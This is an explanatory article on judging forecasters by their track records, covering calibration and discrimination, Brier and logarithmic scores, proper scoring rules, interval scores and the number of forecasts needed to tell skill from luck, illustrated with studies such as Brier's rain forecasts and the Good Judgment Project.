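# Measuring human judgment over time: track records, calibration scores and their use in organizations

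## What does it mean for someone's judgment to be good?

Judgment, as psychologists and forecasters study it, means estimating what is true or what will happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Doctors, investors, intelligence analysts and managers all do this as part of their jobs. Measuring judgment means comparing what people said beforehand with what then happened, over enough cases for luck to even out. Meteorologists were debating how to do this before 1900, but most workplaces still don't do it.

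Suppose a product manager tells the board in January that a launch will "probably" succeed. The product sells badly and the company withdraws it in the autumn. One director concludes that the manager has poor judgment. The manager answers that "probably" never meant "certainly", and that the board cut the advertising budget in March. They can't settle the disagreement by looking at the launch, because nobody specified whether "probably" meant 55% or 95%, or what would count as success.

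### Judgment, decision and outcome

The director has also failed to distinguish the judgment, the decision and the outcome. The judgment was the manager's belief about how likely the launch was to succeed. The decision was the board's choice to go ahead. The outcome was what customers did.

A good decision depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A launch that costs $1 million and would bring in $10 million if it worked is worth trying at a 20% chance of success, since it would bring in $2 million on average. A launch with an 80% chance may be a mistake if failure would bankrupt the firm. So a board can make a bad decision even with an excellent estimate of the odds, or happen to make a good one when the estimate is bad.

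Good judgment can also precede a bad outcome. Suppose four in five launches of a certain kind succeed, and nothing distinguishes the new one. One manager gives it an 80% chance of success. Another, upset by one rude customer, gives it 20%. The first manager's judgment is better even if the launch fails.

| | The launch succeeds | The launch fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager who said 80%** | Good judgment, and it looks good | Good judgment, and it looks bad: this was the one failure in five |
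| **Manager who said 20%** | Poor judgment, and it looks poor | Poor judgment that passes for foresight |

Anyone who sees only the failed launch will promote the wrong manager.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar case from a forecasting contest. A question that opened on September 1, 2011 asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the rate of such clashes in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Teams trained in probability scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone, but clearly better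 across the whole set of questions.

In the launch example, we stipulated that the right probability was 80%. In practice, we see only whether the event happened, not what the right probability was, so a single case is weak evidence of how good someone's judgment is.

### Why memory and reputation mislead

People form opinions of each other's judgment without scores, from what they remember and what others say. This evidence is poor, partly because of the words people use to express judgments.

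In 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the chiefs put the chances of success at about 30% and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote their assessment, later said that they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy reportedly took it as something better. Surveys suggest that such misreadings are normal. When researchers asked people what probability they meant by "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The same person will also read a phrase differently in different settings. For example, "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds higher to most people than "a good chance" of rain.

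Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, so an expert who uses it can claim credit if the event occurs and avoid blame if it does not. They also describe two defenses that experts use after a forecast clearly fails, which are that the event almost happened or that it will still happen. An open letter of November 2010 to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, shows how well the second defense works. Its signatories, many of them economists, warned that the Fed's bond purchases risked debasing the currency and causing inflation. The inflation did not come in the years that followed, but the letter gave no deadline, so the signatories could keep saying it was still coming, as the business-education site Commoncog notes in *How Do You Evaluate Your Own Predictions?*.

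Either defense may be true in a given case, and some events do almost happen. But experts say they were nearly right after a forecast misses, and hardly ever say they were nearly wrong after one succeeds, though that would be just as reasonable.

Memory also suffers from hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been more predictable than they were. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students at two Israeli universities for the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China or of his trip to the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space program. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to reproduce their own numbers, and then asked which of the events they thought had happened. For events that students believed had happened, 67%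 of them mostly erred by recalling too high a probability after two weeks, and 84% did after three to six months. For events that students believed had not happened, the expected tendency to recall too low a probability was weak, with 57% mostly erring in that direction.

Those percentages measure how many people erred in the flattering direction, but not how far they erred. Based on the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had originally said 50% would typically remember saying a little over 70% if they believed the event had happened, and a little under 40% if they believed it had not. Going by the probabilities they remembered, few students had ever been much surprised by the outcome.

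In hindsight, people judge others more harshly than themselves. In a companion experiment, which Richards Heuer recounts in a chapter for the CIA (1999), people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated how likely each of four endings had been. Readers who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. Heuer concluded that intelligence analysts looking back overrate their own estimates, while investigators of an intelligence failure think the analysts should have seen it coming.

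Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce that companion experiment. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, but two others, from 2024 and 2025, did not. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, found that the bias occurs under some conditions but is small on average, with a correlation of 0.17 on a scale where 1 is a perfect link. Written records are useful even if people's memories are not badly distorted. The product manager never attached a number to "probably", so there was no number to remember.

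### Writing the forecast down

A probability forecast solves this problem. It is a written statement, made in advance, of the chance that a defined event will happen. The manager could have written "70% that the product has at least 10,000 paying customers on December 31". On January 1, somebody looks up the figure and settles the forecast by determining whether the event happened. A track record is a dated list of such forecasts and their outcomes.

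Each part of the forecast prevents a later dispute about whether it was right. Giving the probability as a number prevents arguments over what "probably" meant. The deadline prevents a forecaster from defending a miss by saying the event will still happen. The threshold of 10,000 customers settles close calls, since 9,700 is a miss, and stops anyone from redefining success in the autumn. Forecasters can change the probability when news comes in, as long as they record the new number with its date and keep the old one.

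Heuer was hampered by the lack of such records when he tried to test hindsight bias on working intelligence analysts. He needed numerical estimates and events with clear outcomes, and CIA estimates seldom included either. He found only a few analysts who qualified. Their results pointed in the same direction as the findings from students but were not clear-cut.

Recording forecasts takes little effort where events are frequent. Commoncog's author, who was helping a friend's company with its marketing, began writing down the probability that the customer would buy after each sales call. Most deals closed or fell through within a couple of months. The author described the early scores as "incredibly bad", which the author had not realized from gut feeling.

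The outcome of a single forecast is very little evidence of how good the forecaster's judgment is. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been right, because three in ten such days should stay dry. Several hundred days of forecasts are enough to check whether it rains about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply.

### Calibration and discrimination

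With a long enough track record, two different virtues come into view, and a person can have one without the other.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination, which some authors call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

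Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is simply repeating the base rate, which is how often an event of that kind happens. After a year the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the days given a 30% chance, but the forecasts haven't helped anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster in the same town gives an 80% chance on a third of days and 5% on the rest, and it rains on 80% and 5% of those days. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, but also distinguishes days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely. Similarly, if 60% of a company's projects succeed, a manager who gives every project a 60% chance is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which projects are more likely to succeed.

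The opposite fault, discrimination without good calibration, is at least as common. An example is a set of 85 real rain forecasts that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It rained on 7% of the occasions when the forecast chance was below 20%, and on half of those when it was 80% or more. The forecasts separated wetter periods from drier ones, but the high probabilities were much too high. This is overconfidence, which means giving probabilities more extreme than the forecaster's accuracy warrants. Brier advised adjusting the scale, which is possible when the forecasts already distinguish wetter periods from drier ones but would not help a forecaster who says 30% every day.

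### From weather to world politics

Those 85 forecasts come from the short paper that gave the field its standard measure. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about how scoring affects forecasters. Under many of the schemes then in use, forecasters could score better by playing the system than by reporting what they thought, and some found it easier to analyze the score than the weather. Brier proposed what is now called the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. Those with no skill should state the base rate. When his colleagues at the US Weather Bureau tried the score on six-hour rain forecasts, some disliked finding out how rarely they could predict rain with confidence.

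The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years on a study of political experts, collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on questions such as whether apartheid would end without violence or a coup would oust Gorbachev. Typically, the expert divided ten points among three possible futures according to how likely each seemed, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election. *Expert Political Judgment*, published in 2005, reports that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical rules. Those whom Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many small ideas, did better than the hedgehogs, who explained the world through one big idea.

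Popular accounts summarized this as experts doing no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues have since objected that the study was not designed to elicit people's best performance. It had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part. The study left open how well such people could do when they were trying to win.

Forecasting tournaments test people's judgment directly. The organizers write questions with deadlines, everyone forecasts the same events, and the organizers rank the entrants by accuracy once the outcomes are known. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before January 1, 2012. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) recount in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report on intelligence analysis called for systematic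 tracking of analysts' accuracy. In September 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, opened the tournament of its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program, which ran until 2015.

Five research teams competed, and each could recruit anyone and combine their forecasts in any way. According to the government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the teams faced about 100 questions a year and sent new forecasts every day to an independent evaluator, who compared them with the simple average of a group of ordinary forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. The case study reports an improvement of about 70% over that benchmark, while Tetlock and colleagues report 60% over the average of their own untrained forecasters working alone. Both figures describe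 a crowd's forecasts after an algorithm had weighted them and made them more extreme, so they don't measure how good any one person was.

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. In the first two years, their average age was 36, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. The project paid $150 to anyone who answered at least 25 questions in the first year, regardless of accuracy. It randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training, to test whether teamwork and training helped. After each year, it put the top 2%, its "superforecasters", into their own teams. Over four years, the volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 events.

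They were educated and unusually willing, and not a sample of the officials whose judgment the sponsor most wanted to improve. According to the case study, professional analysts often had no training in thinking in numbers and were reluctant to give forecasts that someone could score. Letting people stay anonymous helped, as it had in Tetlock's earlier study.

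## How is a record of probability forecasts scored?

Scoring a settled forecast takes two numbers: the stated probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between them over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

A 90% forecast costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Suppose a manager has made 30 forecasts, using only three probabilities:

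| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 2.40 |
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 2.20 |

The squared gaps add up to 7.10, and dividing by 30 gives a Brier score of 0.237. This is barely better than the 0.25 the manager would have scored by saying 50% every time. Still, the manager clearly knew something about the events, since those given 90% happened more than twice as often as those given 20%.

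Published Brier scores come on several scales. Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so a rain forecast counts once for "rain" and again for "no rain", and the worst possible score is 2. *Calibration in Context* (2026) still uses that version. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) halves the sum and makes it negative, so that higher is better. To identify which scale a published score uses, a reader can calculate the score for always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions, which is 0.25 on the scale used here, 0.5 on Brier's and −0.25 on MacKay's.

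### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability b, and reports p. The forecaster expects to pay (1 − p)² with probability b, and p² with probability 1 − b:

Expected score = b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²

= p² − 2bp + b

= (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The forecaster's report does not affect b(1 − b). The other term is zero when p equals b and positive otherwise, so reporting b gives the lowest expected score. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that an error raises the expected score by its square, whatever the true probability. Exaggerating by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score, and exaggerating by 30 points adds 0.09.

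A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to a 1968 article by Winkler and Murphy, and the general idea to 1952.

Some natural-looking scores, such as the average gap without the squaring, are not proper. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 70% expects an average gap of 0.42 by saying 70%, but only 0.30 by saying 100%. Everyone would do best to round their forecasts to 0% or 100%, and the record would no longer show what they believed. Even a proper score loses its effect if people care about something other than their average, such as a bonus for passing a cutoff or first place in a contest. MacKay was leading one of the football contests with a few games to go, and protected the lead by submitting probabilities more cautious than the calculated ones.

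### Splitting the score into three parts

The manager's 0.237 mixes the difficulty of the questions with two kinds of skill. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits Murphy with the now standard way of separating them, published in 1973. It groups together the forecasts that gave the same probability, and then:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. It equals the score of someone who gave the base rate every time. To get discrimination, take the squared distance between each group's frequency and the base rate, and average it over all the forecasts. Miscalibration is the same kind of average, but of the squared distance between each group's frequency and the probability that the forecaster stated. (Some authors call this last part reliability.)

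In the manager's record, 16 of the 30 events happened, so the base rate is 53.3% and uncertainty is 0.533 × 0.467 = 0.249. The other parts come from the three groups:

| Forecast | Share that happened | Squared distance from the base rate | Squared distance from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.054 | 0.010 |
| **Average** | | **0.029** (discrimination) | **0.017** (miscalibration) |

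The Brier score is therefore 0.249 − 0.029 + 0.017, which comes to 0.237 before rounding.

The 0.249 comes from the questions, and the manager could not have changed it. It is close to the maximum of 0.25 because about half the events happened. For events that happen one time in ten, it would be 0.09, so a low Brier score may be due to easy questions and doesn't prove good calibration. In one of Hoessly's simulations, based on osteoporosis survey data, every predicted risk was 10 percentage points too high, but the typical score was still 0.064 because only 7% of people had the disease.

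The manager gained 0.029 by telling likely events from unlikely ones. This gain, called discrimination, can never exceed uncertainty, and here it is about 12% of uncertainty. Raising discrimination would take better information or better thinking about individual cases.

The manager lost the 0.017 by attaching the wrong probabilities to those distinctions. This loss canceled more than half of the gain from discrimination, and it is the easiest part of the score to fix. If the manager had forecast 70%, 60% and 30% for the same three groups of events, the score would have been 0.220.

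A real record with almost the same uncertainty as the manager's shows how much discrimination can matter. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found uncertainty of 0.240, discrimination of 0.182 and miscalibration of 0.016, for a Brier score of 0.074. The analysts' miscalibration was about as large as the manager's, so nearly all of the difference in their Brier scores came from discrimination. However, the analysts were underconfident, while the manager is overconfident. Squaring the gaps hides their direction, so a forecaster also needs to look at the calibration curve.

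### The calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated record lies on the diagonal from lower left to upper right. In the manager's record, the 20% point is above the diagonal, at 30%, the 60% point is on it, and the 90% point is below it, at 70%. The line through these points is flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. A steeper line would indicate underconfidence, and a line entirely below the diagonal would mean that the manager's probabilities were too high across the range.

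With ten forecasts per point, luck alone could move the points a lot. The curve should also show how many forecasts each point represents. The forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning would have a single point, exactly on the diagonal.

Most people use more than three probabilities. If a forecaster has used 62%, 65% and 68% once each, the scorer has to pool similar forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and the choice of bins can change both the curve and the miscalibration figure. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, quote a review warning that this choice lets an analyst "fudge results", on purpose or by accident. They recommend basing the bins on the data. The scorer sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighboring groups whenever the higher forecasts came true less often than the lower ones. The manager's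 frequencies of 30%, 60% and 70% already rise, so nothing needs merging. If eight of the 60% forecasts had come true and only seven of the 90% forecasts, the scorer would have merged them into one group of 20 with a frequency of 75%.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, or log score. It is also proper. To calculate it, take the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, take its natural logarithm and drop the minus sign. The two scores treat a mild error similarly but differ greatly over a confident miss:

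| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

A forecaster who was 99% sure of the wrong answer receives a penalty about a fifth larger than one who was 90% sure under the Brier score, and twice as large under the log score. The log score's penalty for being certain of the wrong answer is infinite, so good forecasts on other questions cannot offset it.

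Whether the manager beats the base rate depends on the scoring rule. The manager's average log score for the 30 forecasts is 0.692, slightly worse than the 0.691 from giving the base rate every time, but the manager's Brier score is slightly better than the base rate's. The results differ because of the 90% forecasts, three of which missed. They add exactly as much to the Brier score as ten forecasts of 50% would have, but about 10% more to the log score.

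The choice of score can also change how real forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had answered the same 21 questions about world events on a public forecasting website. The correlation between their rankings on the Brier score and the log score was only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The person who came third on the Brier score came last on the log score because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. The sample was small, and earlier researchers had usually found that the popular scores ranked forecasters in much the same order. But Dimitriadis and colleagues found a similar reversal among four sets of solar flare forecasts. The Korean space weather agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than those from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite log score, the worst possible,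 because they had given zero probability to something that happened.

People disagree about whether the log score's severity is a virtue. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that under the log score, a wrongly stated zero is "an unforgivable sin". MacKay finds the penalty fitting in some settings, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. An organization using the log score can avoid infinite penalties by banning forecasts of 0% and 100%.

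The log score has another advantage when a question has more than two possible answers, because it depends only on the probability given to the actual result. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana at football. One person had given a Brazil win 55%, a draw 45% and a loss 0%. Another had said 50%, 30% and 20%. The first person gets the better log score, but the second gets the better Brier score because the first had put so much on a single wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, whoever gave the actual result the higher probability gets the better score under both rules.

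### Rare events

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the score because it ranks forecasts of rare events wrongly. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 25%. The first gets the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.100 against 0.1125. Jewson finds this absurd, because the first forecaster treats an event that happens one time in ten as impossible, while the second only somewhat overestimates its probability.

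Hoessly agrees that many people would prefer the 25% forecast, but shows that the Brier score is at least consistent. On average, the forecast closer to the true probability in percentage points always scores better. Here the true probability is 10%, so the 0% forecast is off by 10 points and the 25% forecast by 15. Jewson intuitively measures the error as a ratio instead.

Which measure is better depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone will take a precaution if the forecast probability is above some threshold, which is lower the less burdensome the precaution is compared with the harm it prevents. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 1966 result that the Brier score equals the average loss of people who act on the forecasts, if their thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

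In Jewson's example, the two forecasts lead to different actions only for people with thresholds between 0% and 25%. For those with thresholds below 10%, the precaution is worth taking, but they skip it if they trust the 0% forecast. People with thresholds between 10% and 25% waste money on the precaution if they trust the 25% forecast. The second range is wider, and mistakes near 25% cost the most, so the 25% forecast does more harm on average. But a safety officer who can prevent a fatal accident cheaply has a threshold far below 10% and would be better off with the 25% forecast.

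So Jewson's objection holds for people like the safety officer, but fails as a general case against the Brier score. The log score gives more weight to very low and very high thresholds, which suits forecasts of rare disasters. Flores and colleagues propose a version of either score that averages over only the thresholds that matter, such as 5% to 20% for a medical test. For a company that mostly forecasts sales, deadlines and hires, the Brier score is a reasonable default. An organization should choose its score before the outcomes are known, so that nobody can pick the score that makes them look best. According to the explainer *Scoring Rules*, the public forecasting site Metaculus uses versions of the log score, while another, Good Judgment Open, compares each person's Brier score with the community's.

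### The area under the ROC curve

A second measure of discrimination, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, uses only the order of the forecasts. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, counting a tie as half. A forecaster who cannot tell the two kinds of event apart gets 0.5, and one who ranks every event that happened above every event that did not gets 1.

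The manager's record has 16 events that happened and 14 that did not, which makes 224 pairs. The event that happened had the higher forecast in 119 of them, and 66 were ties, which each count as half. The area is therefore (119 + 33)/224, or 0.68. Mandel and Barnes found 0.94 for the intelligence forecasts.

The curve comes from treating the forecasts as alarms. If the manager raises an alarm only when the forecast is at least 90%, the alarm sounds for 7 of the 16 events that happened, a hit rate of 44%, and for 3 of the 14 that did not, a false alarm rate of 21%. Lowering the threshold to 60% raises the hit rate to 81% and the false alarm rate to 50%. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the curve.

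The area depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it does not measure calibration. If the manager had said 9%, 6% and 2% instead of 90%, 60% and 20%, the area would still be 0.68, though the forecasts would have been terribly calibrated. The area is therefore useful for finding people who can tell cases apart but give the wrong probabilities, and unsuitable as an overall grade. Even for measuring discrimination, Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer the discrimination part of the Brier score. They cite the statistician David Hand's criticism that the area's relative weighting of false alarms and misses depends on the forecasts themselves, so two forecasters are held to different standards.

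### Skill scores

A Brier score of 0.237 means little to most people. A skill score makes it easier to read by comparing it with the score of a simple baseline on the same questions:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, or 100%. One who matches the baseline scores zero, and one who does worse scores below zero. If the baseline is always giving the base rate, the manager's skill score is 1 − 0.237/0.249, or about 5%. Correcting the calibration errors would raise it to about 12%.

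The baseline has to be one that someone could have used at the time. Brier's paper includes ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on the 0–2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, which gives the forecaster a skill score of 55%. But nobody knew in advance that it would rain 30% of the time. If past weather had suggested 20%, that baseline would have scored 0.44, and the skill score would be 57%. The difference is small here, but it grows when the base rate shifts unexpectedly.

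Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, because they divide by the baseline's score, which also depends on the outcome. Suppose the baseline forecast for a single question is 10%. If the event does not happen, the baseline scores 0.01, and dividing by that multiplies the forecaster's loss by 100. If the event happens, the baseline scores 0.81, and dividing multiplies the loss by only about 1.2. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% would get the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.5%. The incentive to distort fades as the number of forecasts grows, and subtracting the forecaster's score from the baseline's avoids the problem. Neither method makes it fair to compare people who answered different questions.

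### Scoring numerical estimates

Many workplace forecasts are about quantities, such as how many customers a product will have or how many weeks a project will take. For these, a forecaster can give an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true figure 80% of the time. The product manager might say "between 6,000 and 15,000 customers". There should be a 10% chance that the true figure is below the lower end and a 10% chance that it is above the upper end.

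The simplest check is coverage, the share of intervals that contained the truth. Of 50 intervals given at 80% confidence, about 40 should contain it. If only 25 do, the ranges are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends checking each end of the intervals separately. If the truth was above the upper end in all ten misses out of 50, coverage is exactly 80% but the forecaster's estimates are too low. Overall coverage can also hide errors that cancel out, for example if the narrow intervals contain the truth 60% of the time and the wide ones always do.

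Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. A forecaster could say "between zero and a billion customers" four times out of five and give an extremely narrow range the fifth time. Coverage would be about 80%, but the forecasts would be uninformative. A good forecaster makes the intervals as narrow as possible while keeping the right coverage.

The interval score rewards both. For an 80% interval, the score is the interval's width plus, if the truth falls outside, ten times the distance from the truth to the interval. For other levels, the multiplier is 2 divided by the intended share of misses, so it is 40 for a 95% interval. Lower scores are better. Counting in thousands, the range from 6 to 15 scores 9 if the product gets 9,700 customers. If it gets 18,000, the score is 9 + 10 × 3 = 39. A more cautious range, from 5 to 20, would score 15 in both cases.

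A quantile score does the same for one end of the interval at a time. For the upper end of an 80% interval, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which the truth exceeds the stated number and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the number by one unit reduces the penalty by 0.9 if the truth is above it and adds 0.1 if the truth is below. These effects balance on average when the truth has a 10% chance of being above the number, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their honest estimate of that point. The lower end works the same way with the two penalties swapped, and ten times the sum of the two quantile scores equals the interval score.

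Gneiting and Raftery used a simulation to show what coverage misses. They generated a series of numbers whose uncertainty rose and fell over time, and compared three ways of setting 95% intervals, with 100,000 forecasts each:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the current uncertainty | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Give the same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
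| Make the average width as small as possible | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Of the three measures, only the interval score ranked the best method first. Coverage could not distinguish between the three methods. Ranking them by average width would have wrongly favored the third method, which kept its average low by shrinking the interval to a single point when uncertainty was greatest, which is when people most need a wide range.

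The interval score is in the units of the forecast, so one question measured in millions of dollars can outweigh twenty measured in weeks. To prevent this, *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasting by AI models, takes logarithms of the estimates and outcomes before scoring, which keeps the score proper. Taking logarithms works only for quantities above zero.

A forecaster can also split the average interval score to see what to change. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) splits it into the average width and a penalty that depends on how often the intervals missed and by how much. Suppose a manager's 80% intervals for customer numbers average 9,000 wide, and 40% of them miss, by an average of 2,000. In thousands, the score is 9 + 10 × 0.4 × 2 = 17. If every miss was by at least 1,000, moving both ends outward by 1,000 would have raised the width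 to 11 and cut the penalty from 8 to 4, for a score of 15.

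## How many forecasts does it take to tell skill from luck?

Telling skill from luck often takes hundreds of forecasts, though the number depends on how large a difference in skill one wants to detect. MacKay starts with the simplest case, a series of events that each have a 50% chance of happening, like coin flips. A forecaster who knows this says 50% every time and always scores 0.25, so luck doesn't affect the score. A forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off says 60% on some questions and 40% on others. This forecaster scores 0.4² = 0.16 when the event goes the way they leaned and 0.6² = 0.36 when it doesn't.

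These scores average 0.26, only 0.01 worse than the perfect forecaster's. But each score is 0.10 above or below that average, so on a single question luck changes the score ten times as much as the forecaster's error does.

The effect of luck on an average score shrinks slowly as questions are added, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Its typical size (the standard deviation) over N questions is the size for one question divided by √N. After 100 questions it is 0.1/10 = 0.01, the same as the penalty for the error. Luck helps the inaccurate forecaster by at least that much about 16% of the time, so this forecaster still has about a 16% chance of beating the one who knows the true odds. After 400 questions the typical size of luck is 0.005, half the penalty, and the chance falls to about 2%.

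If the events are like coin flips, the inaccurate forecaster wins a 100-question contest when at least 56 events go the way they leaned, which is not unusual. Over 400 questions, they need at least 221.

Larger errors are much easier to detect, because the squared cost grows faster than the luck, which is only proportional to the error. For even-chance events, the same arithmetic gives:

| Size of the error | Cost in expected Brier score | Questions until the cost is twice the typical luck |
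|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 400 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 100 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 44 |

### Comparing two people on the same questions

An organization can compare the scores of two people who answered the same questions. This removes some of the luck, because a surprising event usually worsens both scores. Comparing staff with a perfect forecaster would require knowing the true odds of events such as a merger or a coup, and nobody knows them.

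That shared luck can be large. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 questions whose true chances ran from 5% to 95%. Someone who knew all of those chances would score 0.1675 on average, but luck alone would put their score anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.20 in 95% of contests. A manager who sees one person's score of 0.19, with nothing to compare it with, therefore learns little about that person's skill.

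Suppose Ann gives an event probability p and Ben gives it q. With y for the outcome as before, the difference between their scores is:

(p − y)² − (q − y)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2y)

Since y is either 0 or 1, the outcome can change this difference by 2(p − q), twice the gap between the two forecasts. If Ann says 80% and Ben says 70%, Ann scores 0.05 better than Ben when the event happens and 0.15 worse when it does not, a swing of 0.20.

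If the true chance is t, the standard deviation of the difference is the swing times √(t(1 − t)). That square root is never more than one half, so the luck on one question is never more than the disagreement itself. For N questions:

Typical luck in the average difference ≤ D/√N

Here D is their typical disagreement (strictly, the square root of the average squared disagreement). The limit holds whatever the true chances were. If Ann and Ben typically disagree by 0.1 and have answered 100 questions, luck accounts for at most about 0.01. MacKay treats a gap of more than twice that, 0.02, as convincing. If Ann averages 0.19 and Ben 0.22, Ann is very probably the better forecaster on questions of this kind. If they average 0.20 and 0.21, it is too early to say who is better.

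The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. Twenty forecasts that all depend on whether there is a recession provide far less evidence about skill than twenty unrelated ones.

The same test can compare a forecaster with a baseline. The manager in the earlier example scored 0.237 on 30 forecasts, and forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.249. The manager's forecasts typically differed from the base rate by 0.29, so luck could shift the comparison by as much as 0.29/√30 = 0.053, over four times the manager's lead of 0.012. It would take roughly 2,000 forecasts to make a lead that small convincing.

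### Why a contest winner may not be the best forecaster

MacKay won the first football contest held by York's mathematics department, which covered the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup finals. On MacKay's scale, with the minus sign dropped, the winning score was 0.298, compared with 0.333 for giving a win, a draw and a loss equal chances. The head of department, who took probabilities from bookmakers' odds, finished second, 0.002 behind. As a rule of thumb, MacKay suggests that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to show skill rather than luck. In the two contests that used the Brier score, less than 0.01 separated first place from third, and MacKay concludes that both winners were probably lucky. The contest could rank the top 15 to 20 people only to within three to five places.

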